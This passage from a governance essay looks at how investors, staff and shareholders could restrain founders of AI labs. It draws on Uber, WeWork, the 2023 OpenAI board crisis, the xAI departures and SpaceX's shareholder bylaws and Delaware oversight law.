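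When Uber was preparing to go public in April 2019, each share carried one vote. SoftBank held 16.3 per cent, Benchmark 11 per cent and Kalanick 8.6 per cent, according to Fortune's *Term Sheet* (2019).

### WeWork's prospectus

Neumann had much firmer control of WeWork. In its IPO prospectus of 14 August 2019, WeWork disclosed that his high-vote stock would carry 20 votes per share, while new investors' stock would carry one. He would have more than half of the votes and could decide who sat on the board. This would also make WeWork a "controlled company", which stock exchange rules excuse from having certain board committees.

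The prospectus also disclosed Neumann's private dealings with the company. Fortune (2019) reported that WeWork leased property from landlords in which he had, or had once had, a large interest, and that he had arranged a $500 million line of credit against his shares. CTech's *WeWork's Prospectus* added that he had cashed in shares worth about $700 million before the listing. One unusual clause would have halved the votes of the high-vote shares if he and his wife, Rebekah, did not give $1 billion to charity within ten years.

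According to Lincoln Daily News' *Founder's grip on WeWork may be hard for investors to stomach*, Charles Elson, a corporate governance specialist at the University of Delaware, thought an independent person should lead planning for Neumann's successor. He added that this hardly mattered at WeWork because the family would stay in control regardless.

Those disclosures threatened WeWork's valuation, which was based on the price one investor, SoftBank, had agreed to pay. SoftBank first invested $3 billion in 2017 and was WeWork's only source of equity from then on, according to the *Verified Complaint* that a committee of directors at The We Company, WeWork's parent, later filed against SoftBank. In January 2019 SoftBank agreed to pay $1.5 billion in April 2020 for new shares at $110 each, which implied a valuation of $47 billion. At about the same time, it bought existing shareholders' stock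 for $54 a share.

### Three rounds of cuts to Neumann's votes

WeWork badly needed the listing to succeed, because up to about $9.5 billion depended on public investors buying its shares. It had hoped to sell about $3.5 billion of shares, according to Bloomberg's *WeWork plows ahead on IPO, reshapes board to counter skepticism* (2019). Its lawyers at Skadden (2019) told the US securities regulator that lenders had also committed up to $6 billion, which WeWork expected to become available when the listing was complete.

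On 13 September WeWork tried to win those investors over by cutting Neumann's stock from 20 votes a share to ten and giving the board power to remove him as chief executive, according to Axios' *WeWork reins in CEO to save IPO* (2019). AP's *WeWork to list shares on Nasdaq, reduce CEO's voting power* (2019) noted that Neumann would still have held most of the votes. A board that dismissed him would therefore have risked being voted out.

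By a rough calculation, the first cut in Neumann's votes per share, from 20 to ten, would still have left him with a majority. In March 2020, he and his holding company had about 14 per cent of WeWork's shares, counting options and warrants. If every other share carried one vote, a stake of that size would carry about 77 per cent of the votes at 20 votes a share, 62 per cent at ten and 33 per cent at three.

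On 16 September WeWork postponed its listing. The following weekend, the press reported that some directors, including SoftBank's, wanted Neumann out as chief executive, according to WQAD's *WeWork CEO Adam Neumann is stepping down* (2019). He resigned on 24 September, stayed on as non-executive chairman, and agreed to have his votes cut to three per share. By then, estimates of the company's value had reportedly dropped below $20 billion, according to WGBH's *WeWork CEO Steps Down As IPO Stalls* (2019).

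The cut to three votes per share was to apply after a listing, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2019). The price of WeWork's bonds initially fell after Neumann stepped aside, and on 30 September the company postponed the listing indefinitely.

### SoftBank's rescue

By October WeWork was about to run out of money. J.P. Morgan was trying to arrange a loan, which depended on $1.5 billion that SoftBank had already promised WeWork. On 11 October SoftBank offered a rescue of its own. According to the We Company, SoftBank's chief operating officer, Marcelo Claure, then threatened to withhold the $1.5 billion if WeWork borrowed elsewhere.

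The committee of directors knew of no legitimate ground for SoftBank to refuse to pay. It still gave way, partly because the threat put the alternative loan in doubt and partly because SoftBank was offering about $2.5 billion more. The company's right to SoftBank's money was worth little because it could run out of cash before a court enforced that right.

The parties signed the rescue on 22 October, on terms set out in the Delaware case *In re WeWork Litigation* (Chancellor Bouchard, 2020). SoftBank would provide $1.5 billion for new shares and up to $5.05 billion in loans. It would also offer to buy up to $3 billion of stock from Neumann and other shareholders at no less than $19.19 a share, 83 per cent below the January price. On 30 October SoftBank and its Vision Fund gained the right to name five of the ten directors. Neumann left the board and signed a proxy that let it vote his shares.

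As part of the rescue, the board expected Neumann to sell shares in the buyout and thought he might also receive cash for a consulting role. But SoftBank cancelled the share purchase on 1 April 2020, arguing that WeWork had not met the conditions. Shareholders had offered to sell more than 90 per cent of the eligible shares and received nothing from the cancelled offer. Neumann and the directors' committee both sued. In October 2020 Bouchard let most of Neumann's contract claim against the Vision Fund proceed but dismissed a separate claim that SoftBank and the fund had breached their fiduciary duties, because it duplicated the contract claims.

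### How long it took

How quickly investors removed each founder depends on what counts as the first public warning. Fowler's post is the natural starting point for Uber, but a passenger raped by a driver in India had already sued in January 2015, alleging that Uber had neglected basic safety procedures. For WeWork, counting from the prospectus gives only a minimum time, because the Wall Street Journal had already reported some of Neumann's dealings.

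| Event | Date | Time until the founder resigned as chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Uber: passenger's safety lawsuit | January 2015 | About 29 months |
| Uber: Fowler's blog post | 19 February 2017 | 121 days |
| Uber: Holder's recommendations | 13 June 2017 | 7 days |
| Uber: investors' letter | 20 June 2017 | Same day |
| WeWork: prospectus | 14 August 2019 | 41 days |
| WeWork: listing delayed | 16 September 2019 | 8 days |

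Taking away the founders' extra votes took longer. Uber's board approved one vote per share 226 days after Fowler's post, but the change could not take effect until SoftBank's deal closed. Neumann signed his proxy 77 days after WeWork's prospectus.

Both founders stepped down soon after large investors decided to act. Most of the delay came earlier, while investors learned what had happened, waited to see whether the company could repair the damage, or agreed among themselves.

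### Why the founders gave way

Of the two founders, only Neumann could clearly have won a shareholder vote. But his votes could not force anyone to buy WeWork's shares or lend it money, and by late September the company had almost no other options. If he had stayed, he might have kept control of a company that could not pay its bills.

He also had a personal financial reason to go. The 100.8 million shares that he and his holding company owned in March 2020 would have been worth about $11 billion at SoftBank's $110 a share, but only about $1.9 billion at $19.19. He had also used WeWork stock to back his credit line, so a further fall in its value could have caused him trouble with his lenders.

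By September 2019 SoftBank, Neumann's most important ally, also wanted him out. In mid-2018 the two had proposed buying out WeWork's other shareholders and becoming its main owners. In October 2019 SoftBank held about 27 per cent of the stock and had named only two directors, so it could not have removed him by votes alone, but it controlled WeWork's next $1.5 billion in funding.

Uber needed cash less urgently than WeWork did. It was burning through billions of dollars, but Benchmark's case against Kalanick rested on his conduct, not a shortage of money. He faced a likely fraud suit, investors with two and a half times his votes, and a co-founder who was publicly criticising the company. The planned share sale to SoftBank mattered more in October than in June. Kalanick's stake was worth almost $7 billion at the $69 billion valuation, and he could sell part of it only if the deal closed.

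The effect of governance alone is harder to judge. Axios reported that many of WeWork's prospective investors objected more to Neumann than to the business, while AP gave equal weight to doubts about whether the company could make money. According to The National's *WeWork CEO steps down and cedes control after investor revolt*, shareholders turned against Neumann because the valuation had plunged. Fortune (2019) attributed the revolt to the governance problems in the prospectus and a string of stories about his behaviour. The two explanations are compatible, since investors may tolerate a founder's control while the company's value is rising and object to it once the value starts to fall.

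### How far the comparison holds for an AI lab

At both companies the founder controlled how money was spent, but investors could refuse to supply more. The same would be true of an AI lab that, like Thinking Machines Lab, needs outsiders to pay for its hardware. Investors could make their next payment conditional on removing the founder's extra votes. Uber provides a precedent, since its move to one vote per share was tied to SoftBank's investment.

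Investors have the most leverage before a lab has the money for a training run. If a lab has enough cash for a year and a dangerous run would take four months, its founder could start the run as late as the eighth month and finish before needing another investor. If the lab had to raise money before starting the run, investors could stop it by refusing to invest.

The 121 days between Fowler's post and Kalanick's resignation are about as long as that hypothetical run. Even WeWork's 41 days would be too long to stop a release a week away. Investors would have to act on early test results instead of waiting for public damage, and a board seat does not guarantee that they would see those results. Benchmark had a partner on Uber's board and still claimed it had not known what the investigators had found.

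Investors could also readily recognise the harm at Uber and WeWork. Lawsuits, self-dealing, losses and bad publicity lowered the value of their shares. A reckless training run might raise that value for a while, because a lab that skips tests can release its model and charge for it sooner. According to the We Company, SoftBank itself pressed WeWork to grow at all costs and left Neumann's behaviour unchecked while investing more. That accusation comes from SoftBank's opponent in court, but Uber's board had also supported Kalanick for years while he expanded the business.

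Competition among investors would weaken a threat to withhold money from a lab. WeWork had one source of equity, and its only alternative loan depended on the same source. Uber had less bargaining power than its size suggested, because SoftBank threatened to invest in its rival Lyft if its deal with Uber failed. A sought-after lab can replace a fund that refuses, so a refusal would be much more effective if the largest backers acted together, as Uber's five investors did.

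Some labs may not need outside investors. Meta can pay for its models from the profits of its other businesses, so nobody can use a funding round to pressure Mark Zuckerberg. A founder with a large enough personal fortune could also fund a training run alone.

Murati's reported terms at Thinking Machines would give her better legal defences than Kalanick had, since she could block a board decision to move to one vote per share. Investors could make new funding conditional on her first giving up the extra votes through a charter change rather than a side letter. Their protective provisions would then let them block any reversal. Kalanick went back on his written promise within days, whereas Neumann had already handed his votes to the board when SoftBank took over.

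Removing the founder would not be enough to stop a run, because whoever takes over could continue it. At WeWork, SoftBank and its Vision Fund controlled about two-thirds of the votes by March 2020, including Neumann's, and SoftBank had used its position to cut by almost 90 per cent the price of the shares it had promised to buy. An investor that gained control of an AI lab this way might be more careful than the founder, or might want its money back sooner. Investors who wanted to stop a particular run would have to make that an explicit condition of their funding, along with the founder's departure.

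## OpenAI in 2023 and the departures from xAI: what staff can force by leaving

An AI lab's staff can withhold their work, much as investors at Uber and WeWork won by withholding money. This could affect all four decisions, including internal deployment. But staff have only practical leverage, so their power depends on how much the founder would lose if they left. At OpenAI in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and the board gave way within days.

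### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, according to Time. Sam Altman, the chief executive, could not outvote them. On Friday 17 November they dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, replaced him for less than a weekend.

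Late on Sunday, OpenAI named Emmett Shear, who had run the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. The same night Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, hired Altman to lead an AI research group, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI* (2023).

On Monday the staff sent the board a letter telling the directors to resign and to reinstate Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. The signatories said they might otherwise follow the two men to Microsoft, which had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. About 500 people signed at first, and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of the day 747 of the 770 staff (97 per cent) had signed,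 but three directors were still refusing the demands, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and two of those three directors resigned.

### What the 2026 testimony adds

Several of the people involved testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and their testimony helps to explain why the board acted and why the staff revolted. Musk, a co-founder of the company, accused Altman and Brockman of "stealing the charity". The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

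Tallarita wrote in 2024 that the board had dismissed Altman over safety concerns. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, said at the trial that there was no single cause, and pointed to concerns about his honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026). The staff overturned the board's choice of chief executive, but the dispute was not about whether to train or release a particular model, so it is only indirect evidence that they could stop a dangerous run.

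Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had considered his concerns about Altman for about a year before voting to remove him, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". After the vote, he signed the letter demanding Altman's return, and testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported Murati's testimony that Altman had at times been deceptive with her and others. Yet on the Monday of the revolt she had joined colleagues in posting that "OpenAI is nothing without its people".

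Not all 747 signers trusted Altman. Each signature made it more likely that the company would lose its staff, which gave even employees who doubted him a reason to sign.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He testified that Microsoft wanted to stabilise OpenAI and had prepared contingency plans to hire Altman and other staff, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Musk's lawyer argued that Nadella was instrumental in Altman's return and in choosing the new board. Whatever Nadella intended, those plans made it much easier for staff to leave.

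### Why the threat worked

If the 97 per cent of staff who were ready to leave had gone, Shear would have had almost no employees. They signed the letter in a single day, before the directors could recruit replacements or win anyone over. Microsoft offered them similar work under the same leaders, so they risked little by threatening to leave.

Staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back. They held shares in a company worth more than $80 billion, and Time wrote that the firing seemed likely to destroy much of that value. Press reports at the time said employees were about to sell some of their shares to outside investors. That sale might have collapsed if Altman had stayed out.

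The staff also had leverage because nearly all of them still worked at OpenAI, and the board could keep them by giving in. Someone who has already resigned over a training run has much less to bargain with.

A lab's staff can overrule people trying to stop a run as well as people who want to start it. If OpenAI's board had halted a profitable model for safety reasons instead of firing Sam Altman, staff waiting to sell their shares would have had a similar motive to revolt.

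At a founder-controlled lab, staff would have to pressure the founder, who might be the person they would otherwise follow to another company. A threat to leave might still work, because the demand could be smaller. OpenAI's staff demanded that the directors resign, while a founder might only have to delay one run, which could be much less harmful to the founder than losing most of the staff.

### The departures from xAI and Thinking Machines

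Two such labs have lost many senior people, but they left slowly and made no shared demand. Eleven people founded xAI with Musk, and by 28 March 2026 all of them had reportedly left, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Most left in the eight weeks after SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February. One of the last was Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.

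Musk responded to the February departures of the co-founders Jimmy Ba and Tony Wu by dividing xAI into four product areas and telling staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). After the co-founder who oversaw image generation left in March, Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", as Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported.

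No public account links any of these exits to a changed training or release decision, and the departing founders do not appear to have asked for one. Ba predicted in his farewell post that self-improving AI systems could "likely go live" within 12 months, and said he wanted to reconsider "the big picture", according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026). He also thanked Musk and said he was proud of the team's work, which suggests he did not mean the post as a warning. According to eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*, more founders were likely to leave because the merger gave them a chance to cash in their stock options.

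The exits may have slowed xAI. By mid-March its "biggest AI bet" had stalled, according to a headline in Fortune (2026). Such a delay is an unreliable safeguard because it may hold up harmless projects while a dangerous one continues, and it can end as soon as replacements arrive. SpaceX still raised $75 billion when it listed in June. Its filing did not mention the departures, according to a shareholder group quoted in Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

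Thinking Machines lost three members of its founding team to OpenAI on 14 January 2026: Barret Zoph, its chief technology officer, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. An OpenAI executive said the move had been "in the works for several weeks", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). Murati posted that the company had "parted ways" with Zoph and that Soumith Chintala would succeed him. Another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had already gone to Meta. Of the main founders, only Murati and John Schulman, the chief scientist, remained, according to Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* (2026).

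The company later released its own models, and nobody has publicly attributed the January departures to a dispute about safety. Both cases therefore show how a founder copes with losing senior staff, but not whether staff could stop a particular run.

### What weakens the threat

Labs pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, over time. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there, two months before any of his shares would vest, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic listed on the stock market ten weeks later, and most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). At a private lab, staff may be unable to sell even vested shares until the company arranges a sale, and a founder who controls the board can influence when that happens.

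Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can stop departing staff from explaining why they left, and without an explanation outsiders cannot easily tell a protest from an ordinary change of job. In June 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Shortly before, OpenAI had dropped exit terms under which departing staff could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. xAI's terms are not public. Whistleblower laws could help staff speak out, but not recover lost shares.

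Microsoft's job offer strengthened the OpenAI revolt, and any threat to walk out is more credible when many rivals are hiring. Those openings also mean that people who leave one lab over a danger often continue similar work at another. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2026 because he thought Anthropic was more open about safety. A walkout might therefore stop one founder's run but speed up a competitor's.

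The size of a walkout matters less than who joins it. Suppose a training run normally uses 40 specialists but could continue with as few as 20. Then 21 refusals would stop it, while 300 resignations in other departments might not. The founder can raise the number of refusals needed by hiring, or by giving AI more of the work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that models were doing more of that work every month, including building infrastructure and designing experiments. If this continues, staff will lose leverage as the models become more dangerous.

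The people most worried about a model are likely to resign before their colleagues do. In May 2024 two leaders of OpenAI's safety work quit. One, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", Time reported, and he soon joined Anthropic. Two resignations could not empty OpenAI, as the 747 threatened in 2023 could have. The two departures also removed people who might have objected to later decisions, and the staff who stayed were probably less inclined to refuse to carry those decisions out.

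### A statement with no threat attached

Staff can also speak out together without leaving. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately ..." automated AI development. It did not ask any lab to stop a run, and the signatories did not threaten to resign.

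The letter's signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies, as thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This made signing less risky for their staff, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many would defy their employer.

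The signatories were spread unevenly across companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list saved on GitHub that day, has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Anthropic supplied 533 and OpenAI 330, together about three-quarters of the total. Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls the vote, had 62. Thinking Machines had six, led by Schulman, and xAI had none. Company size explains some of the difference, since six people are a larger share of a start-up than of Meta. By 30 July the total had reached 1,273 and included xAI employees, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). Sutskever, who now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, had signed by early August (Willison, 2026).

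Many signatories explained why they appealed to a government. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Schulman hoped labs would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Brandon Houghton, also of OpenAI, warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems.

The statement did help to make slowing down a respectable position. On 4 September, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state AI laws called on the labs to work together on pacing. Later that month Amodei argued that frontier progress should slow enough to give companies and governments time to deal with the risks. Altman and Musk quickly agreed, and Anthropic had outsiders evaluate its latest model before release, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants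 to Pace A.I* (2026). People also had the recent Hugging Face breach in mind, so it is hard to tell how much influence the statement itself had.

Its request to Washington met resistance from President Trump, who by December 2026 had taken a strong stance against pacing frontier AI development or any binding AI rules, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Musk's agreement with Amodei placed no enforceable limit on xAI either, and he could change his mind without asking anyone.

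### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, resigned publicly on 8 September, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". He had spent about three years working on pretraining at the two companies. According to Mint, he had raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to a safety role, but felt that even a safety role would make him complicit in the race.

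He asked his former colleagues to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). By November he had a more specific demand, that Anthropic refuse to build AI systems that autonomously develop their successors. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

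Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views in about a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making models do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. On 5 October Coxon told a New York City Council hearing that "some kind of slowdown" at the frontier might be necessary, according to News.at's German-language article *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026). Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were also called to the hearing.

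Coxon won public attention and a hearing, but there is no public sign that Anthropic cancelled a training run or held back a model because he left. On 19 November, its first day of trading, the company was worth about $1.3 trillion. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reported that Coxon was outside its headquarters with protesters and told AFP that only political action would slow the labs. Anthropic's chief executive had publicly called for a slower pace, so a resignation at a lab whose founder wanted to go faster would probably achieve even less.

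### What a staff veto would need

Staff could get closer to a veto if as many people as backed *Pacing the Frontier* made an ultimatum like the one that worked at OpenAI. Before a run began, the people needed to carry it out could agree to stop work if the model failed a named test or the lab refused an outside evaluation. The founder would then know in advance that the run depended on meeting those conditions.

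Staff would need to agree to act together before the danger appeared, because organising during a run could take too long. OpenAI's staff organised in a day, but they had Microsoft's job offer and wanted the same outcome as their investors. Investors would probably oppose a group that refused to work on a valuable model. The group would need money to replace lost pay and shares, and perhaps a promise from other labs not to hire its members for the same kind of run. Even then, the founder could divide the work so that few people saw a failed test, or hire people outside the agreement.

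## SpaceX and xAI: whether shareholders can sue a controlling founder over catastrophic risk

If directors or officers damage a company, a shareholder can sue them on the company's behalf (a derivative suit). A judge can then order them to pay or to stop, even if the founder controls the shareholder vote. At SpaceX, which owns xAI, Elon Musk can win every shareholder vote, and the company's bylaws (its internal rules) also block most ways to sue him.

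### Musk's hold on SpaceX

SpaceX listed on Nasdaq on 12 June 2026. It sold 555.6 million shares at $135 each, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The final prospectus, which SpaceX filed on the day of the listing, put Musk's share of the votes at about 82 per cent, according to a programmer's blog, orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft of 3 June, gives the same figure and describes the share structure and bylaws in detail.

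The public holds Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. As long as any Class B share exists, Class B holders alone elect 51 per cent of the directors, rounded up. That is five directors on the nine-member board that Reuters reporter Echo Wang described in April. Musk holds about 93 per cent of Class B, so he can choose and dismiss those five, and his majority of the total vote lets him elect the other four.

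Musk can already vote 1.3 billion shares that he has not yet earned, which carry about a fifth of all the votes. He will earn a billion of them only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and founds a colony of a million people on Mars (Ervine, 2026, *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal*).

Only a majority of Class B can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. SpaceX's board cannot dismiss him, whereas OpenAI's board could dismiss Sam Altman, even though it could not make the dismissal last. The arrangement has no end date. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large asset owners, objected three days before the listing. In *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), it asked for one vote per share, or at least a date on which the extra votes would lapse.

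Shareholders would also struggle to put a safety question to a vote. A proposal needs backers who have held 3 per cent of the voting shares for six months and who solicit the holders of at least 67 per cent of the votes. Because the other shareholders together hold about 18 per cent of the votes, anyone who wanted a vote on limiting Musk's training runs would have to ask Musk for his support.

### What it takes to bring a suit

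Most claims about safety would be derivative, because they allege that managers failed to look after the company. SpaceX's bylaws allow such a suit only from shareholders who together own at least 3 per cent of the shares, the highest threshold that Texas law permits. At the final IPO price, a 3 per cent stake was worth about $53 billion, based on the valuation in UPI's *SpaceX final IPO share price set, company valued at $1.77 trillion*. At the mid-September share price of around $148, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Drops Apple From AI Antitrust Suit, Keeps Aiming At OpenAI* (2026), it was worth about $58 billion.

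SpaceX was expected to float barely 4 per cent of the company (Fortune, 2026), and 3 per cent of the whole company equalled about 70 per cent of the 555.6 million shares on offer. Early investors have been able to sell more shares since then, so a 3 per cent block has become easier to assemble, but several very large funds would still have to agree on a lawsuit. Musk and Antonio Gracias are the only holders in the prospectus's ownership table who meet the threshold alone. Gracias, whose investment firm's funds own almost 4 per cent, sits on the board that a plaintiff would be suing. One share is enough to sue at a Delaware company that has not adopted such a rule.

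A group that cleared the bar would have to sue in the Texas Business Court, a state court for commercial disputes, without a jury. If that court could not hear a claim, the claim would go to arbitration, a private hearing whose decision binds both sides. Shareholders may not combine their claims in either place unless SpaceX agrees. National Law Review's *SpaceX's Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications* calls this ban on class actions perhaps the most consequential part of the bylaws. The ban matters most for claims that SpaceX misled investors, for example by hiding a known danger in a model, because a small investor's loss rarely justifies the cost of a separate case.

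The ban may not survive in court. US Supreme Court rulings under the Federal Arbitration Act strongly support class-action waivers in arbitration agreements, but SpaceX's separate waiver for court cases lacks that support. Lawyers interviewed for *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* (Jarvis, 2026) said that a challenge is certain and that SpaceX could face an impractical number of arbitrations. SpaceX has partly prepared for this by requiring that, if more than three similar claims arrive within three years, all but the first wait for the first to finish.

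The 3 per cent rule looks more likely to hold up in court. SpaceX disclosed that a federal district court had found a similar threshold enforceable at another Texas company, although later courts could disagree.

### The Delaware duty of oversight

SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, but Delaware's courts have produced most of the law on boards that ignore danger, and that law would apply to many other labs.

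Directors' duty to monitor legal compliance began with a case about Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. In 1996, Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. He thought a claim that they had failed to do so was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

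Delaware's Supreme Court turned this into a test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). A shareholder must show either that directors utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls, or that they had a system and consciously ignored its reports. Either way, the directors must have known they were neglecting their duty. The court treated this as disloyalty. A company's charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

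*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made claims easier to bring. Listeria in Blue Bell Creameries ice cream had killed three people. The company followed some food safety rules, but its board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of the subject and no procedure for managers to report problems. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company whose only product was ice cream.

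Two years later the Court of Chancery let a similar case proceed against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The directors' insurers paid most or all of a $237.5 million settlement. In January 2023 the court held in a case about McDonald's that officers also have oversight duties within their own areas. A lab's head of safety or chief scientist could therefore be sued for hiding warnings from the board.

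A plaintiff needs detailed facts before the court will order the other side to hand over evidence. In Delaware the shareholder must also explain why the board could not fairly decide whether to sue, usually by showing that at least half of the directors face a serious risk of liability or depend on someone who does. Showing that the founder elected them is not enough. The Blue Bell and Boeing plaintiffs got their facts by demanding board minutes, and their best evidence was that the minutes did not mention safety.

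### Why a lawful training run is hard to attack

After the 2008 financial crisis, Citigroup's shareholders argued that its directors had ignored warnings about losses on risky mortgages. The Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claim in 2009 because the alleged failure concerned business risk. Directors have no discretion to break the law, even for profit, because Delaware allows companies to pursue only lawful business. But shareholders want directors to take business risks, and a judge looking back at a loss cannot easily tell a reckless gamble from a sensible one that failed.

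A case about the software company SolarWinds is closer to an AI lab's situation. Hackers had reached the company's customers by planting malicious code in its product, and shareholders alleged that the board had neglected cybersecurity. In 2022 the court dismissed the case because the directors had not caused the company to break the law and their weak reporting system was not evidence of bad faith.

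Suppose a founder tells the board that a new model has a 1 per cent chance of helping someone cause mass deaths, and the directors discuss the tests, record their reasons and approve the run. If no law forbids the run, the Citigroup and SolarWinds rulings probably protect them. They would be more likely to be held liable if the lab had no procedure for telling the board about dangerous test results, as at Blue Bell. Oversight law therefore puts more pressure on a lab to report risks to its board than to avoid them.

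In a shareholder suit, harm to the public counts only to the extent that it also harms the company. In 2024 James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that the company's directors should consider how its business harmed the wider economy, where most investors have the rest of their savings. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company. On this view, it would be hard to challenge a training run that offered a lab large profits and mainly endangered other people.

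Legislators can change this by passing a safety law. If a statute such as California's SB 53 requires a lab to follow its own published safety framework, directors who knowingly let the founder ignore it are approving a breach of the law, and the Citigroup defence no longer applies. The statute need not give shareholders a right to sue, because the claim rests on the directors' duty to the company. Even modest legal requirements, such as keeping records of tests, might help, because it is easier to prove that a company broke them than that it broke a general duty to be safe.

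Shareholders have already used this approach against a founder who controls an AI developer. In 2012 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to a privacy order with the US Federal Trade Commission. After a 2018 scandal over the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, shareholders sued Mark Zuckerberg and other directors and officers, alleging that they had let the company break the order. The Court of Chancery let the case proceed in 2023, and the parties settled in July 2025, on the second day of trial, for $190 million, according to later press reports. Zuckerberg's majority of the votes did not prevent the suit, which took seven years to resolve.

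Scholars disagree about whether courts should keep distinguishing illegality from risk. Stephen Bainbridge argued in 2009 that managing risk is inseparable from taking it, so judges who policed risk management would end up second-guessing risk-taking. John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon argued in 2014 that directors and officers of banks whose failure could damage the whole economy should be liable for excessive risks, because diversified shareholders lose more from the wider damage than they gain from the bank's profits. Their reasoning applies at least as well to an AI catastrophe. But applying it would require a court to judge how risky an untrained model is, and the *McRitchie* ruling weighs against their argument. For now, a legislature is more likely than a court to extend the duty.

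### Duties of controlling shareholders in three states

Shareholders can usually vote in their own interest, but in Delaware a controlling shareholder owes fiduciary duties to the company and the other shareholders when using that control. Most cases concern conflicts of interest, such as a founder selling another of his businesses to the company. In 2016, for example, Tesla bought SolarCity when Musk owned about 22 per cent of each company. Tesla's shareholders argued that he controlled Tesla through his ties to its board and his domineering style. The courts upheld the deal after years of litigation, though Tesla directors had settled for $60 million, according to The Korea Times' *Musk's public endorsement of SpaceX-Tesla deal may throw a wrench in talks* (2026).

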